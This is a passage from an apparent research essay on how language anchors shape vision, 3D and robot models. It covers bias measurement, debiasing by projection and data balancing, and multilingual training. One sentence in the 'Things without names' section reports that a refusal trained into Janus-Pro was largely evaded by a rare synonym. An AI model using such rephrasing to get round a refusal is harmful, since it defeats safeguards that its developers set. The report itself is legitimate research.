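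Kachaev and colleagues tested 12 categories, including emotions and celebrities, but none compares how a model treats different demographic groups. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment on a vision-language-action model. The cube test would work well for this. Researchers could ask the robot which of two pictured people is holding a stethoscope and compare error rates between groups, then ask which one is a criminal and check whether it chooses one picture more often than the other.

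### Changing only the anchor

To find out how much bias a 3D encoder takes from text, researchers would need to train it several times on the same shapes and change only the anchor. Hadgi and colleagues came close when they compared Point-BERT trained alone with versions fitted to CLIP. But those versions also had a different training task, and the study did not measure bias. A cleaner design would use the same contrastive loss throughout, with these frozen targets:

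| Version | Target for the 3D encoder | What changes from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Image encoder trained without text | |
| B | Image encoder trained on the same pictures with captions | Captions shape the image target |
| C | As B, plus text that calls both kinds of vessel "cup" | Text becomes a direct target |
| D | As C, but the text calls tall vessels without handles "tumblers" | One word becomes two |

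The point-cloud architecture, rendered pictures, embedding size and number of training steps would stay the same. Each version would need several runs from different random starts to show how much results vary by chance.

The test should compare only shapes with shapes, because version A has no words. For each encoder, researchers could rank all pairs of shapes by closeness and express each rank as a percentile, since raw cosines from different encoders are not directly comparable. They would also need control pairs that look about as different as the two vessels but keep the same captions in C and D. The effect of sharing a word is then

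$$E=(r^{C}_{\text{vessels}}-r^{C}_{\text{control}})-(r^{D}_{\text{vessels}}-r^{D}_{\text{control}})$$

where $r$ is a pair's average percentile, with 100 the closest. If the vessels score 90 in version C and 70 in version D, and the controls score 80 and 78, then $E$ is $10-(-8)=18$ points. An $E$ near zero would mean that the image target or the geometry had kept the vessels apart despite the shared word.

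A test for social bias would need a similar set of figures, with male and female bodies in the same clothes and with the same tools. One set of captions would use "nurse" mainly for women, and another would use it equally for both sexes. Researchers could then check whether a woman in scrubs lies closer to other nurses than a man in the same scrubs does. They should also check that each encoder still recognises scrubs, since an encoder that has learned too little to tell uniforms apart might show no bias for that reason alone.

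If version A already associates women with nursing, captions are not necessary for the association. If the association appears only in version B, captions can pass it through the image encoder to a 3D encoder that never receives text. Training the 3D encoder would be affordable, but the matched image encoders for A and B would cost more because researchers would have to train both from scratch on the same pictures.

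## Does a pull towards language make it the more correct representation?

Even if later studies showed that vision and 3D models drift towards language, language might still represent the world less accurately than pictures or shapes do. Four claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings have more coherent neighbourhoods than embeddings of pictures or shapes | Comparisons of neighbour lists that control for noise and for how people sorted the items |
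| Training moves other models towards those neighbourhoods | Measurements of the same models at several stages of training |
| Language is a convenient anchor | Comparisons of cost and performance with other anchors |
| Language represents the world more accurately or completely | Tests against facts that somebody established without relying on the wording |

Coherent neighbourhoods can still be wrong. If a museum files all its bowls as plates, checking whether similar records sit together won't reveal the mistake. Moving towards a reference doesn't guarantee correctness either, because the reference may be wrong. If everyone in an office sets their watch by a clock that is five minutes fast, the watches will agree but all show the wrong time. A convenient reference isn't necessarily more accurate. Pilots and air traffic controllers from different countries speak English because they need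 a common language, which doesn't mean that English describes aircraft better than Turkish does.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that language is more accurate, but readers could easily conclude from their hypothesis that better models resemble language because language describes the world correctly.

### The case for language

A photograph records one moment from one position, so it may not show facts that a sentence can state, such as that a mushroom is poisonous or that a sealed box is empty. Speakers have also had thousands of years to learn which distinctions are worth naming, and words for the others tend to disappear. A vocabulary may therefore draw on the experience of far more observers than any collection of photographs.

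Text contains a lot of information about the physical world. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews research on people born blind, who learn what animals look like largely through language. Their judgements of shape, size and texture mostly agree with those of sighted people, and the two groups differ most on colour. Models trained on text have also developed internal states that correspond to positions on an Othello board and to coordinates in space and time.

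Agreement between models also supports the view that language is the more correct representation. When observers independently report the same thing, the most likely explanation is often that the report is true. Similarly, if many separately trained models organise things as language does, perhaps the world is organised that way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis to convergent realism, a view in the philosophy of science that successful theories gradually reveal the structure of the world.

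### Witnesses who read the same pages

How much agreement proves depends on how independent the observers are. If they are fully independent, each report $r_i$ multiplies the odds in favour of a statement $S$:

$$\frac{P(S\mid\text{reports})}{P(\text{not }S\mid\text{reports})}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_i\mid S)}{P(r_i\mid\text{not }S)}$$

Suppose each witness is right 80% of the time and the odds start out even. One report in favour raises the odds to 4 to 1. Three independent reports raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if two of the witnesses only repeat what the third told them, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

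Large language models learn from overlapping portions of the public web, so they fall somewhere between these extremes. If $n$ models make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging their answers reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging this number of independent models would:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured such correlations for 15 models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation was 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme items. At 0.65, the 15 models are worth about 1.5 independent ones under the formula. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. Possible causes include similar training text and features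 of the questions. An audit showed that mistakes in the answer key were not the main source.

Larger models have produced even higher figures, but these are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so three people who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had read nothing in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more often, so better models do not necessarily make more independent errors.

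Models can also have similar embeddings when their answers are wrong. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 14 language models on 800 problems. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, compared with 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The difference was clear for science questions and for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but negligible for common-sense questions. In mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods lead to a correct result in arithmetic, so successful models have to work alike. Some of the similarity does not come from learning, since networks with random weights scored 0.864 against one another and trained ones only 0.612. Still, the results give no reason to treat high similarity as a sign that models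 are correct.

A vision model trained without captions gets its data from cameras, although people chose where to point them. Its agreement with a language model is therefore better evidence of correctness than agreement between two language models. But this agreement supports only what the two models have in common, which is mostly broad categories, according to the large tests by Koepke and colleagues. It also gives no reason to prefer one model's representation to the other's. For example, if a photograph and a caption both indicate a cup, that is evidence that there is a cup, but it doesn't show which of the two is more accurate about the handle.

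### Four chairs and one word

Language could still be an excellent compression of experience, even if language models are poor evidence of its accuracy. But, as in the information-bottleneck example, a compression is good or bad only for a given purpose. For example, the purpose might be to tell whether each of four chairs stacks with others of the same model.

| Object | Word | Room for another seat between the legs | Stacks |
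|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic garden chair | chair | Yes | Yes |
| Steel school chair | chair | Yes | Yes |
| Padded armchair | chair | No | No |
| Office chair on wheels | chair | No | No |

The word "chair" is hard to improve on for someone who has to name the objects in a room, because it separates all four chairs from the tables and lamps and leaves out every other detail. It is useless to someone who has to fit the chairs into a cupboard and needs to know which ones stack. Two of the four chairs stack, so whether a given one does is one bit of information. That bit comes entirely from the space between the legs, so someone who knows only the word can do no better than chance.

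A detailed point cloud of each chair contains the missing fact. But as with the two vessels, training a 3D encoder to match only the word "chair" does not reward it for keeping that fact.

A longer description, such as the ordinary phrase "stackable chair", would help, but somebody has to look at the legs or try stacking the chairs before writing it. Other tasks, such as getting a chair through a narrow door, need further facts. A description could list every measurement, but it would then be a written copy of the point cloud and lose the brevity that made language attractive as a compression.

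*The Concept of Representation in ML* reaches a related conclusion through a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, and sometimes also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses and always be right. Correlations between the state and what the system sees can't show which is true. The paper favours theories based on how the rest of the system uses the state. Similarity scores such as CKA don't measure this use, so they can't show what a model represents, let alone whether it does so correctly.

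### Language as a shared code

Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook, a table of codes that sender and receiver share. In their account, the word "car" is only an index to content, something like a box on four wheels, that the listener must already have acquired through the senses. The code loses information, so the listener imagines a different car from the speaker's. They cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for common nouns such as "penguin", and people assumed that others shared their version.

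This fits badly with the idea that perfect learning would converge on language. *The Platonic Universe* (2025), which applies the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues to astronomy, describes the ideal as "a perfect, lossless Form of underlying reality". Language works by leaving things out, so it can't be lossless, however useful it is.

Vocabularies seem to be close to efficient. Having more colour words makes a language more precise but harder to learn. Xie and Alanwar cite work showing that the colour terms of more than a hundred languages are close to the best possible trade-off between precision and ease of learning. Others have found similar patterns for the names of containers and animals, and for pronouns. These results support the idea that language is well designed for communication. They don't show that it captures the world as it is, because the colour calculations start from human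 colour perception, and an instrument that detects infrared light would need a different vocabulary.

Describing something in words can also impair people's own memory of it. In a replication by 22 laboratories, people wrote a description of a face 20 minutes after seeing it in a video, and correct identifications from a line-up fell by 16 percentage points. The drop was only 4 points in 31 laboratories where people wrote the description immediately after the video.

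Xie and Alanwar conclude that language belongs at the boundary where a model communicates with people, not in the model's internal representation. They acknowledge that people could then no longer follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

### What models do when text and image disagree

To see how much weight models give each source, Xie and Alanwar borrowed a method from research on human perception. They showed six vision–language models a marker on a ruled line, together with a sentence that gave the marker's position as a range. They varied the blur of the marker and the width of the range, and on some trials made the two disagree slightly. The weight $w$ on the image follows from

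$$\text{answer}=w\times\text{image position}+(1-w)\times\text{text position}$$

If the image puts the marker at 0.40, the text puts it at 0.50 and the model answers 0.47, then $w$ is 0.3. When both sources have bell-shaped errors, the best weight is

$$w^{*}=\frac{1/\sigma_I^2}{1/\sigma_I^2+1/\sigma_T^2}$$

where $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_T$ are the typical errors of the image and the text. If the text's errors are twice as large as the image's, $w^{*}$ is 0.8 and the best answer is 0.42.

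All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but they adjusted too little. Under the most realistic treatment of the stated range, their adjustments ranged from 11% of the ideal for Phi-4-multimodal to 82% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The average weight on the image was between 0.01 and 0.49, while the ideal was between 0.15 and 0.54. Between 39% and 78% of answers copied the middle of the stated range. With a clean image and an exact sentence, however, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, more than it gave the text.

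In another test, the models mostly followed the image. The researchers recoloured familiar objects, for instance making a banana purple, and asked the models what colour they were. On clean images, the models gave the colour shown 64 to 79% of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points for objects with a usual colour.

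Tests of two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, showed how much instruction-following depends on training. In simulated scenes, the researchers replaced the original instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. The table shows how often each policy carried out the new instruction.

| Policy | Training scenes where only the instruction identified the task | Training scenes where the layout also identified it |
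|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97% | 28% |

When the layout was enough to predict the task during training, OpenVLA-OFT ignored the words entirely. In those scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed neither task in 42% of cases. Xie and Alanwar also tried to make OpenVLA-OFT rely on a new visual cue by painting a square into every training picture, with a different colour for each task. It still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. They think the policy had no need to learn the squares because it could already follow instructions.

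Four of the six vision–language models in these experiments share a Qwen language model, rewording the prompt changed the weights, and the robots operated only in simulation. Despite these limits, the experiments do separate a source's influence from its accuracy. In the marker test, the researchers decided which source was more reliable on each trial, and some models copied the text even when it was the less reliable one.

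### Five-legged dogs

Text can also mislead a model when the prompt contains nothing false. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual version. For animal legs, accuracy was 2.12%. Yet the output of vision encoders contained the information needed to count the legs, since a simple classifier using only that output did so with 95.26% accuracy.

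Newer models do better but still make the same mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 554 pairs of original and altered pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the originals to 49.5% on the altered versions, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about three-quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

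The two studies reach different conclusions about where the expectation comes from. Vo and colleagues found that adding a subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, and they attribute the bias to text. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in the question with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and saw almost no change, so they infer that the bias comes from vision. Neither test can settle this, because a model that recognises a parrot in the picture can use facts it learned from text, whatever the question calls the bird. But pictures could have taught the same expectation, since nearly all photographs of parrots show two legs.

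The expectation that dogs have four legs is accurate, but a model makes a mistake when it uses that expectation in place of the picture it has been given. Text can therefore be a good source on dogs in general without being reliable about a particular dog.

#### How attention scores can mislead

Some claims about text dominance rest on weaker evidence. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared how much attention each text token and each non-text token receives while a model writes its answer:

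$$\text{MDI}=\frac{A_T/N_T}{A_O/N_O}$$

Here $A_T$ and $A_O$ are the total attention to text tokens and to other tokens, and $N_T$ and $N_O$ are the numbers of those tokens. The index reached 157.53 in the last two layers of VideoLLaMA3-7B. It was also above 1 for images, audio and time series, but was 0.20 for a model for graphs (networks of linked items).

The video tokens together received 50.9% of the attention even in the model that scored 157 on the index. The score was that high because there were so many video tokens. Repeating the graph tokens ten times raised the graph model's score from 0.20 to 1.35 without adding any information. In LLaVA-1.5, removing 90% of the image tokens by a method that keeps the informative ones cut the score from 15.63 to 3.46, while accuracy hardly changed (33.23% to 33.70%).

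Wu and colleagues also found that pictures mattered most on the questions with the highest index. Removing the picture cut accuracy on those questions from 30% to 10%. A model that loses two-thirds of its correct answers without the picture must have been using it, although Wu and colleagues take this result as a sign that the model neglects images when it needs them most. They also caution that attention is not a causal measure of importance.

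### Things without names

Pictures contain many things that have no name, so they are a good test of whether language is complete. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a given shape among four candidates in a second picture. Qwen3VL-8B succeeded 99.7% of the time with familiar shapes such as stars, but 57.1% of the time with random squiggles. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on squiggles to 37.7%, apparently because it compared its own poor descriptions. Matching the shapes by the model's internal embeddings was 86.1% accurate.

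The model therefore had visual information that it failed to use when it had no word for the shape. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found a similar loss between the image encoder and the written answer, and *Encoded but Unused* (2026) again found that the main bottleneck was using visual information. Models performed better when Shahgir and colleagues taught them made-up names for the squiggles. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better and made them rely less on names. Models therefore learn to depend on words, and training can change this.

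A model can also draw something that it can't describe. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, while the descriptions failed 45%. Invented characters and other major fabrications appeared only in the descriptions. For example, the model described Harry holding a wand in the second Harry Potter poster, but he holds a sword.

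The team then trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. Both models drew most features correctly but did little better than guessing when asked in words about the same people's hair or eyes, even with multiple-choice answers. In a similar test with abstract pictures, Janus-Pro put shapes in the right position 97% of the time but did worse than chance at naming the position. Training changed only the language-model part of each system, so even knowledge stored there may not be available as words.

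The models were trained to draw from names but not to write descriptions, which explains much of the gap. Aerni and colleagues make a similar point about posters, which websites often show but rarely describe in detail. So their experiments don't prove that anything in the pictures is impossible to describe in words, but they do show that what a model can write doesn't fully reveal what it has learned. This can matter for safety. After being trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet, Janus-Pro refused 89% of plain requests but only 24% of those that used a rare phrase it had learned for the same thing.

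### Which language would be the correct one?

If language is the correct representation, someone has to decide which language. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers distinguish two blues faster when the shades have different names. This advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time. Researchers also compared how easily speakers of 20 languages can name what they perceive through the five senses, and found 13 different rankings. In Malay, shapes are the easiest to name and smells the hardest, while in Umpila, an Australian language, it is the other way round.

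Languages also describe space differently. An English speaker may say that a cup is to the left of a plate, while a speaker of Guugu Yimithirr, another Australian language, would say that it is to the north. If both walk round to the other side of the table, the cup is now on the right but still to the north. Both descriptions are correct. The English one depends on the viewer's position, which helps in reaching for the cup, and the Guugu Yimithirr one depends on the compass, which helps in remembering where the cup stood. Models anchored in the two languages could therefore group the same scenes differently and both be accurate.

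The patterns that languages share are a better candidate for the more correct representation than any single vocabulary. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which English, Chinese and French speakers heard the same story and showed brain activity in a common conceptual space. Some of what languages have in common surely comes from the world, since cups and dogs exist whatever people call them. But speakers everywhere also have similar eyes, hands and memory limits, so we can't tell from shared patterns how much comes from the world and how much from being human. Efficiency doesn't single out one vocabulary either, because languages with few colour words and languages with many can both be close to the best trade-off.

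### Wittgenstein, early and late

The Wittgensteinian hypothesis takes its name from a line in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). In that book, a sentence represents a possible fact by sharing its logical structure, and the limits of language are the limits of what anyone can meaningfully state. This applies to any language that can state facts, so it gives no reason to think that English words for crockery or colours match the world better than another language's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they are reinterpreting the line as a statement about representation learning.

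In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argued instead that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. When a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings one, knowing what the word means is knowing what to do. Wittgenstein later imagines that everyone has a box that nobody else can look into, and that everyone calls what is in their own box a "beetle". People can still use the word in conversation even if their boxes hold different things. Xie and Alanwar use this example to support their view that people share the code but not its contents.

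The later account fits the four chairs better, though neither book is evidence about neural networks. A removal firm and a furniture museum can use the word "chair" for the same objects and still need to distinguish them in different ways. If meaning depends on use in this way, there may be no single structure of language for all models to approach. Anyone who claims that one embedding is more correct than another would also have to name a task, such as stacking chairs, and check which embedding works better for it.

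## Can the anchor be corrected or replaced?

Developers who find an unwanted association in a language anchor can edit the finished model's embeddings, which requires the fewest resources. They can also change the training data, align the other modalities with something besides text, or train the vision model without text.

### Removing a direction

Suppose that the difference between "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" points along a single direction in CLIP's space. If $v$ is a vector of length one in that direction, multiplying an embedding by the matrix

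$$P=I-vv^{T}$$

removes the part of it that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. ($I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is.) With $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ in two dimensions,

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the embedding of "nurse" is (1, 0). Its dot product with $v$ is 0.6, so it leans towards women. Multiplying it by $P$ gives (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling to length one, and its dot product with $v$ is now zero. Suppose also that the embedding of a woman's picture equals that of a man's plus $0.2v$, or (0.12, 0.16). Her picture scores 0.12 higher than his for "nurse" before the projection, and both score the same after it.

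Researchers first used this method on word embeddings. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) applied it to CLIP's text embeddings and left the image embeddings alone. In one test, CLIP classified portraits by hair colour, blond or dark, and was less accurate for some combinations of hair colour and gender. With a large CLIP model, the plain projection increased the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group from 14.9 to 15.9 points.

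The researchers suspected that a few prompts give only a rough estimate of the direction, so they added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Starting from the plain projection $P$, it finds the matrix $Q$ that minimises

$$\|Q-P\|^2+\lambda\cdot\text{mean}\,\|Q(f-m)\|^2$$

where $f$ and $m$ are the embeddings of the female and male prompts in a pair, and the mean is over all pairs. The first term keeps $Q$ near the plain projection, and the second brings the members of each pair together. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. An exact formula gives the answer, so the method needs no training. The calibrated version reduced the gap on the hair test to 10.1 points, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%.

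They also searched a set of faces with neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a smart person", and measured the skew of the top 1,000 results:

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_a\,\log\frac{\text{share of group }a\text{ in the results}}{\text{equal share}}$$

A gender score of 0.206 means that about 61% of the results show the same gender. Calibration lowered this score to 0.102, or about 55%, in a smaller CLIP model but only to 0.200 in the larger one. The larger model's race score improved more, from 0.768 to 0.461.

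Applying a calibration matrix to the prompts of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, modestly reduced gender imbalance. For professions that the researchers had not used to calculate the matrix, the average split went from roughly 79–21 to 75–25.

### Correcting text and images together

A direction estimated from words may differ from the image encoder's direction for the same attribute. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the woman's picture differs from the man's by (0.2, 0) instead of $0.2v$. Projecting the word then reduces the gap only from 0.20 to 0.16.

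Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, found different biases in CLIP's image and text embeddings. In association tests, the image embeddings significantly linked men with careers and women with family. The text embeddings showed their clearest biases in tests of race and of gender and science, and the science result ran against the usual stereotype. Editing only the image or only the text embeddings can also damage the match between pictures and captions that makes CLIP useful.

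The method adds a small network to a frozen CLIP model to estimate the biased part of each embedding, then subtracts that part. Training pushes the estimates for a picture and its caption to follow a similar pattern. It also pushes a corrected caption to match the same pictures whether it says "male" or "female". The table gives gender results for one CLIP model on FairFace, which contains faces, and FACET, which contains photographs of whole people.

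| Version | Skew on FairFace | Skew on FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3% |
| Text corrected (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues) | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1% |
| Text and images corrected (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli) | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.1% |

The joint method barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the skew on FairFace, the dataset it was trained on. It hardly changed the skew on FACET, though part of that skew may come from the collection itself, because the score counts any uneven split as skew. With a larger CLIP model trained on a different set of faces, the joint method lowered the gender skew on FairFace only from 0.185 to 0.175. A correction learned from one set of portraits therefore may not work on other photographs.

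### Biases that nobody listed

Both methods correct only the attributes their developers name. In the example, the vector (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to $v$, and multiplying it by $P$ leaves it unchanged. If that direction links "wedding" with white dresses, the link remains after gender is removed.

Developers could write prompts for weddings in different countries and remove that direction too, but they would first have to notice the problem, and they would need a text encoder that accurately represents the customs they describe. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues found that calibration alone worked well for gender, which is easy to put into a prompt, and less well for the background of a photograph. A culture's idea of an ordinary kitchen or a proper meal is probably even harder to describe in a few phrases.

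Listed biases can also survive through features correlated with the attribute. A nurse's hairstyle or jewellery may still raise a picture's score after the direction for gender is removed. Gonen and Goldberg argued in a 2019 paper that such methods hide gender bias in word embeddings without removing it.

A projection also cannot restore a distinction that is missing from the captions. If two vessels are both captioned "cup", they have the same text embedding $t$, so $Pt$ is also the same for both. To distinguish them, developers need different training data or a different anchor.

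### Balancing the training data

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to remove two kinds of gender bias before training. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, for example when a model matches random pictures with "man" more often than with "woman". Association bias ties a group to something specific, such as an occupation.

Their algorithm gives each image–text pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which serves as its chance of staying in the data. For each occupation, the weights must satisfy

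$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s-\pi)\,y\big]\right|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, $s$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $\pi$ is the desired share of women, $y$ is 1 if the pair concerns the occupation, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. A second condition, without $y$, balances the total numbers of men and women.

In the earlier example, 8,000 of the 400,000 pictures of women and 2,000 of the 600,000 pictures of men were of nurses. Dropping 6,000 pictures of female nurses and 206,000 pictures of men with other captions would leave 394,000 pictures of each gender, including 2,000 of nurses, and remove the gap of ln 6 between the log-ratios. It would also discard three-quarters of the pictures of female nurses, along with whatever else a model could have learned from them. In the actual experiments, balancing removed about 10% of the data.

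Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models and found that balancing the training data reduced both representation bias, such as a general preference for men, and association bias, such as stereotypes about jobs. The last 10% of training largely determined representation bias, so a short period of fine-tuning on balanced data could correct it. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. A developer who balances the data only at the end may therefore correct representation bias but leave most of the association bias.

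They also tried to break indirect links. A model might associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Balancing gender against a list of related things, including computers and briefcases, reduced representation bias further. But it made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

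A later test measured association bias in SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. The test showed the model one man and one woman and had it choose which had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation on FairFace, the gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points, so it still chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time, down from 69%.

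In the CLIP models, balancing the data improved object recognition but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers attribute this to the removal of pairs that show people, who are rare in object tests and common in caption tests. In the SigLIP model, which was trained on more carefully selected data, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5% and caption retrieval also improved. The researchers still call data balancing "insufficient" for fair behaviour in the systems that use these models.

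### Adding the rest of the world

Balancing works on groups and occupations that a detector can recognise. For cultures, developers have mostly tried to broaden the training data. Following recommendations from *No Filter*, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) took 10% of its training pairs from web pages in languages other than English. It also used the gender-balancing method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The multilingual model mSigLIP shows the effect of adding languages without gender balancing. The three models below are similar in size.

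| Model | Gender preference | Income gap | *Dollar Street* accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, English | 33.3 | 30.5 | 55.1% | 82.2% |
| mSigLIP, multilingual | 37.3 | 31.6 | 54.2% | 80.8% |
| SigLIP 2, 10% non-English and balanced | 7.2 | 28.4 | 55.8% | 83.4% |

Gender preference is how far, in percentage points, the model departs from an even split when it matches random pictures with "man" or "woman". The income gap is the largest difference in *Dollar Street* accuracy between income levels.

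Training in many languages did not reduce the preference for men. Balancing the data almost removed it but did little for poorer households, so a model can improve on one problem without improving on the other. SigLIP 2 also has new training losses, and its higher accuracy may come from those rather than from the data.

The fall from 33.3 to 7.2 applies only to the general preference. Tschannen and colleagues report no result for association bias, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found harder to correct. Al Sahili and colleagues still found links between social groups and crime in SigLIP 2.

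Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, went further and collected captions in more than 300 languages, written by people instead of translation programs. Their recipe limits common words so that they do not crowd out rare ones. If a word has more matches than a threshold $t$, the program keeps each matching pair with probability

$$\frac{t}{\text{number of matches}}$$

The original MetaCLIP used one threshold for English to limit how many matches each common word keeps. At a threshold of 170,000, a word with 1.7 million matches keeps about a tenth of them. That threshold would barely limit common words in a language with far fewer captions, so the new recipe sets a separate threshold for each language, chosen so that about 6% of the matches come from rare words.

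Earlier multilingual models had usually done worse in English than their English-only counterparts. The largest *MetaCLIP 2* model scored 81.3% on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for its English-only counterpart, although a smaller one still lost accuracy. The largest model also set records on multilingual tests, including 57.4% on CVQA, the collection of questions about pictures from many cultures. These results show that a model can cover many languages without becoming less accurate in English, but they don't measure stereotypes.

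*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs with the same amount of computation. The larger collection raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% at guessing where *Dollar Street* photographs were taken. It also reduced differences in error rates between groups, but it did not reduce stereotypes, having "no effect on representation and association biases".

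Even the cultural gains were uneven. For the largest model, the error rate in naming *Dollar Street* objects fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%. A model that can tell a Kenyan kitchen from a Swedish one may still treat the Swedish one as the norm when asked only for "a kitchen".

Wang and colleagues also found that filtering the data with CLIP, a common way to improve quality, reduced cultural diversity even at this scale. Raising the share of seven rare languages to 1% each improved results in those languages and on cultural tests, with little loss in the common ones.

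### Binding through images

Developers can also choose a different modality as the anchor. ImageBind, a system from Meta, uses images as the anchor and brings six modalities into one space by pairing the others with them (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Collaborative Representation Learning for Alignment of Tactile, Language, and Vision Modalities*). Point-Bind extends this approach to 3D point clouds. LanguageBind instead fits video, audio, depth and infrared encoders to a frozen text encoder.

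An image anchor can preserve a distinction that a caption omits, such as the one between the two vessels. But ImageBind takes its image encoder from a CLIP-style model, so captions still influence the other encoders indirectly, as they do in *ULIP*. Removing this influence would require training the image encoder without text.

### Centroids and volumes

CentroBind has no fixed anchor. It averages an item's embeddings across all its modalities and fits each encoder to that average, or centroid. For an item with text $t$, picture $u$ and shape $s$, the centroid is

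$$c=\frac{t+u+s}{3}$$

The formula treats all modalities equally, but text still contributes to the centroid. In the vessel example, a centroid of only the text and the picture points along $t+u$, the same direction that *ULIP*'s two targets produced, and the similarity between the vessels is 0.80. Adding a depth image whose embedding is (0, 1, 0) for one vessel and (0, 0, 1) for the other lowers the similarity between the two centroids to 0.44. More modalities reduce the influence of the shared word, provided that their encoders did not learn from the same captions.

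UniBind also uses a centre, which it builds with the help of large models. If those models learned from text, their associations can enter the centre even when it does not coincide with any single caption.

GRAM replaces the separate comparisons with one number for the whole group. It treats the embeddings of an item as the edges of a box with slanted sides and trains the encoders to make the box's volume small. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are the embeddings, the volume is

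$$\text{Vol}=\sqrt{\det(V^{T}V)}$$

For three embeddings of length one with pairwise cosines $a$, $b$ and $c$, this becomes

$$\text{Vol}=\sqrt{1+2abc-a^2-b^2-c^2}$$

Three embeddings at right angles span a volume of 1. The volume falls to about 0.32 if all three pairwise cosines are 0.8, and to zero if the embeddings coincide.

The volume is also zero whenever the three embeddings lie in one plane. If a picture and a caption have identical embeddings, the volume is zero even when the shape's embedding is at right angles to both. In the vessel example, with the text and picture embeddings fixed, any shape embedding in their plane gives the minimum volume. The shape embedding could match the word's, which would merge the two vessels, or the picture's, which would keep them apart. Both give the same volume, so the result depends on the mismatched examples and the encoders' starting weights.

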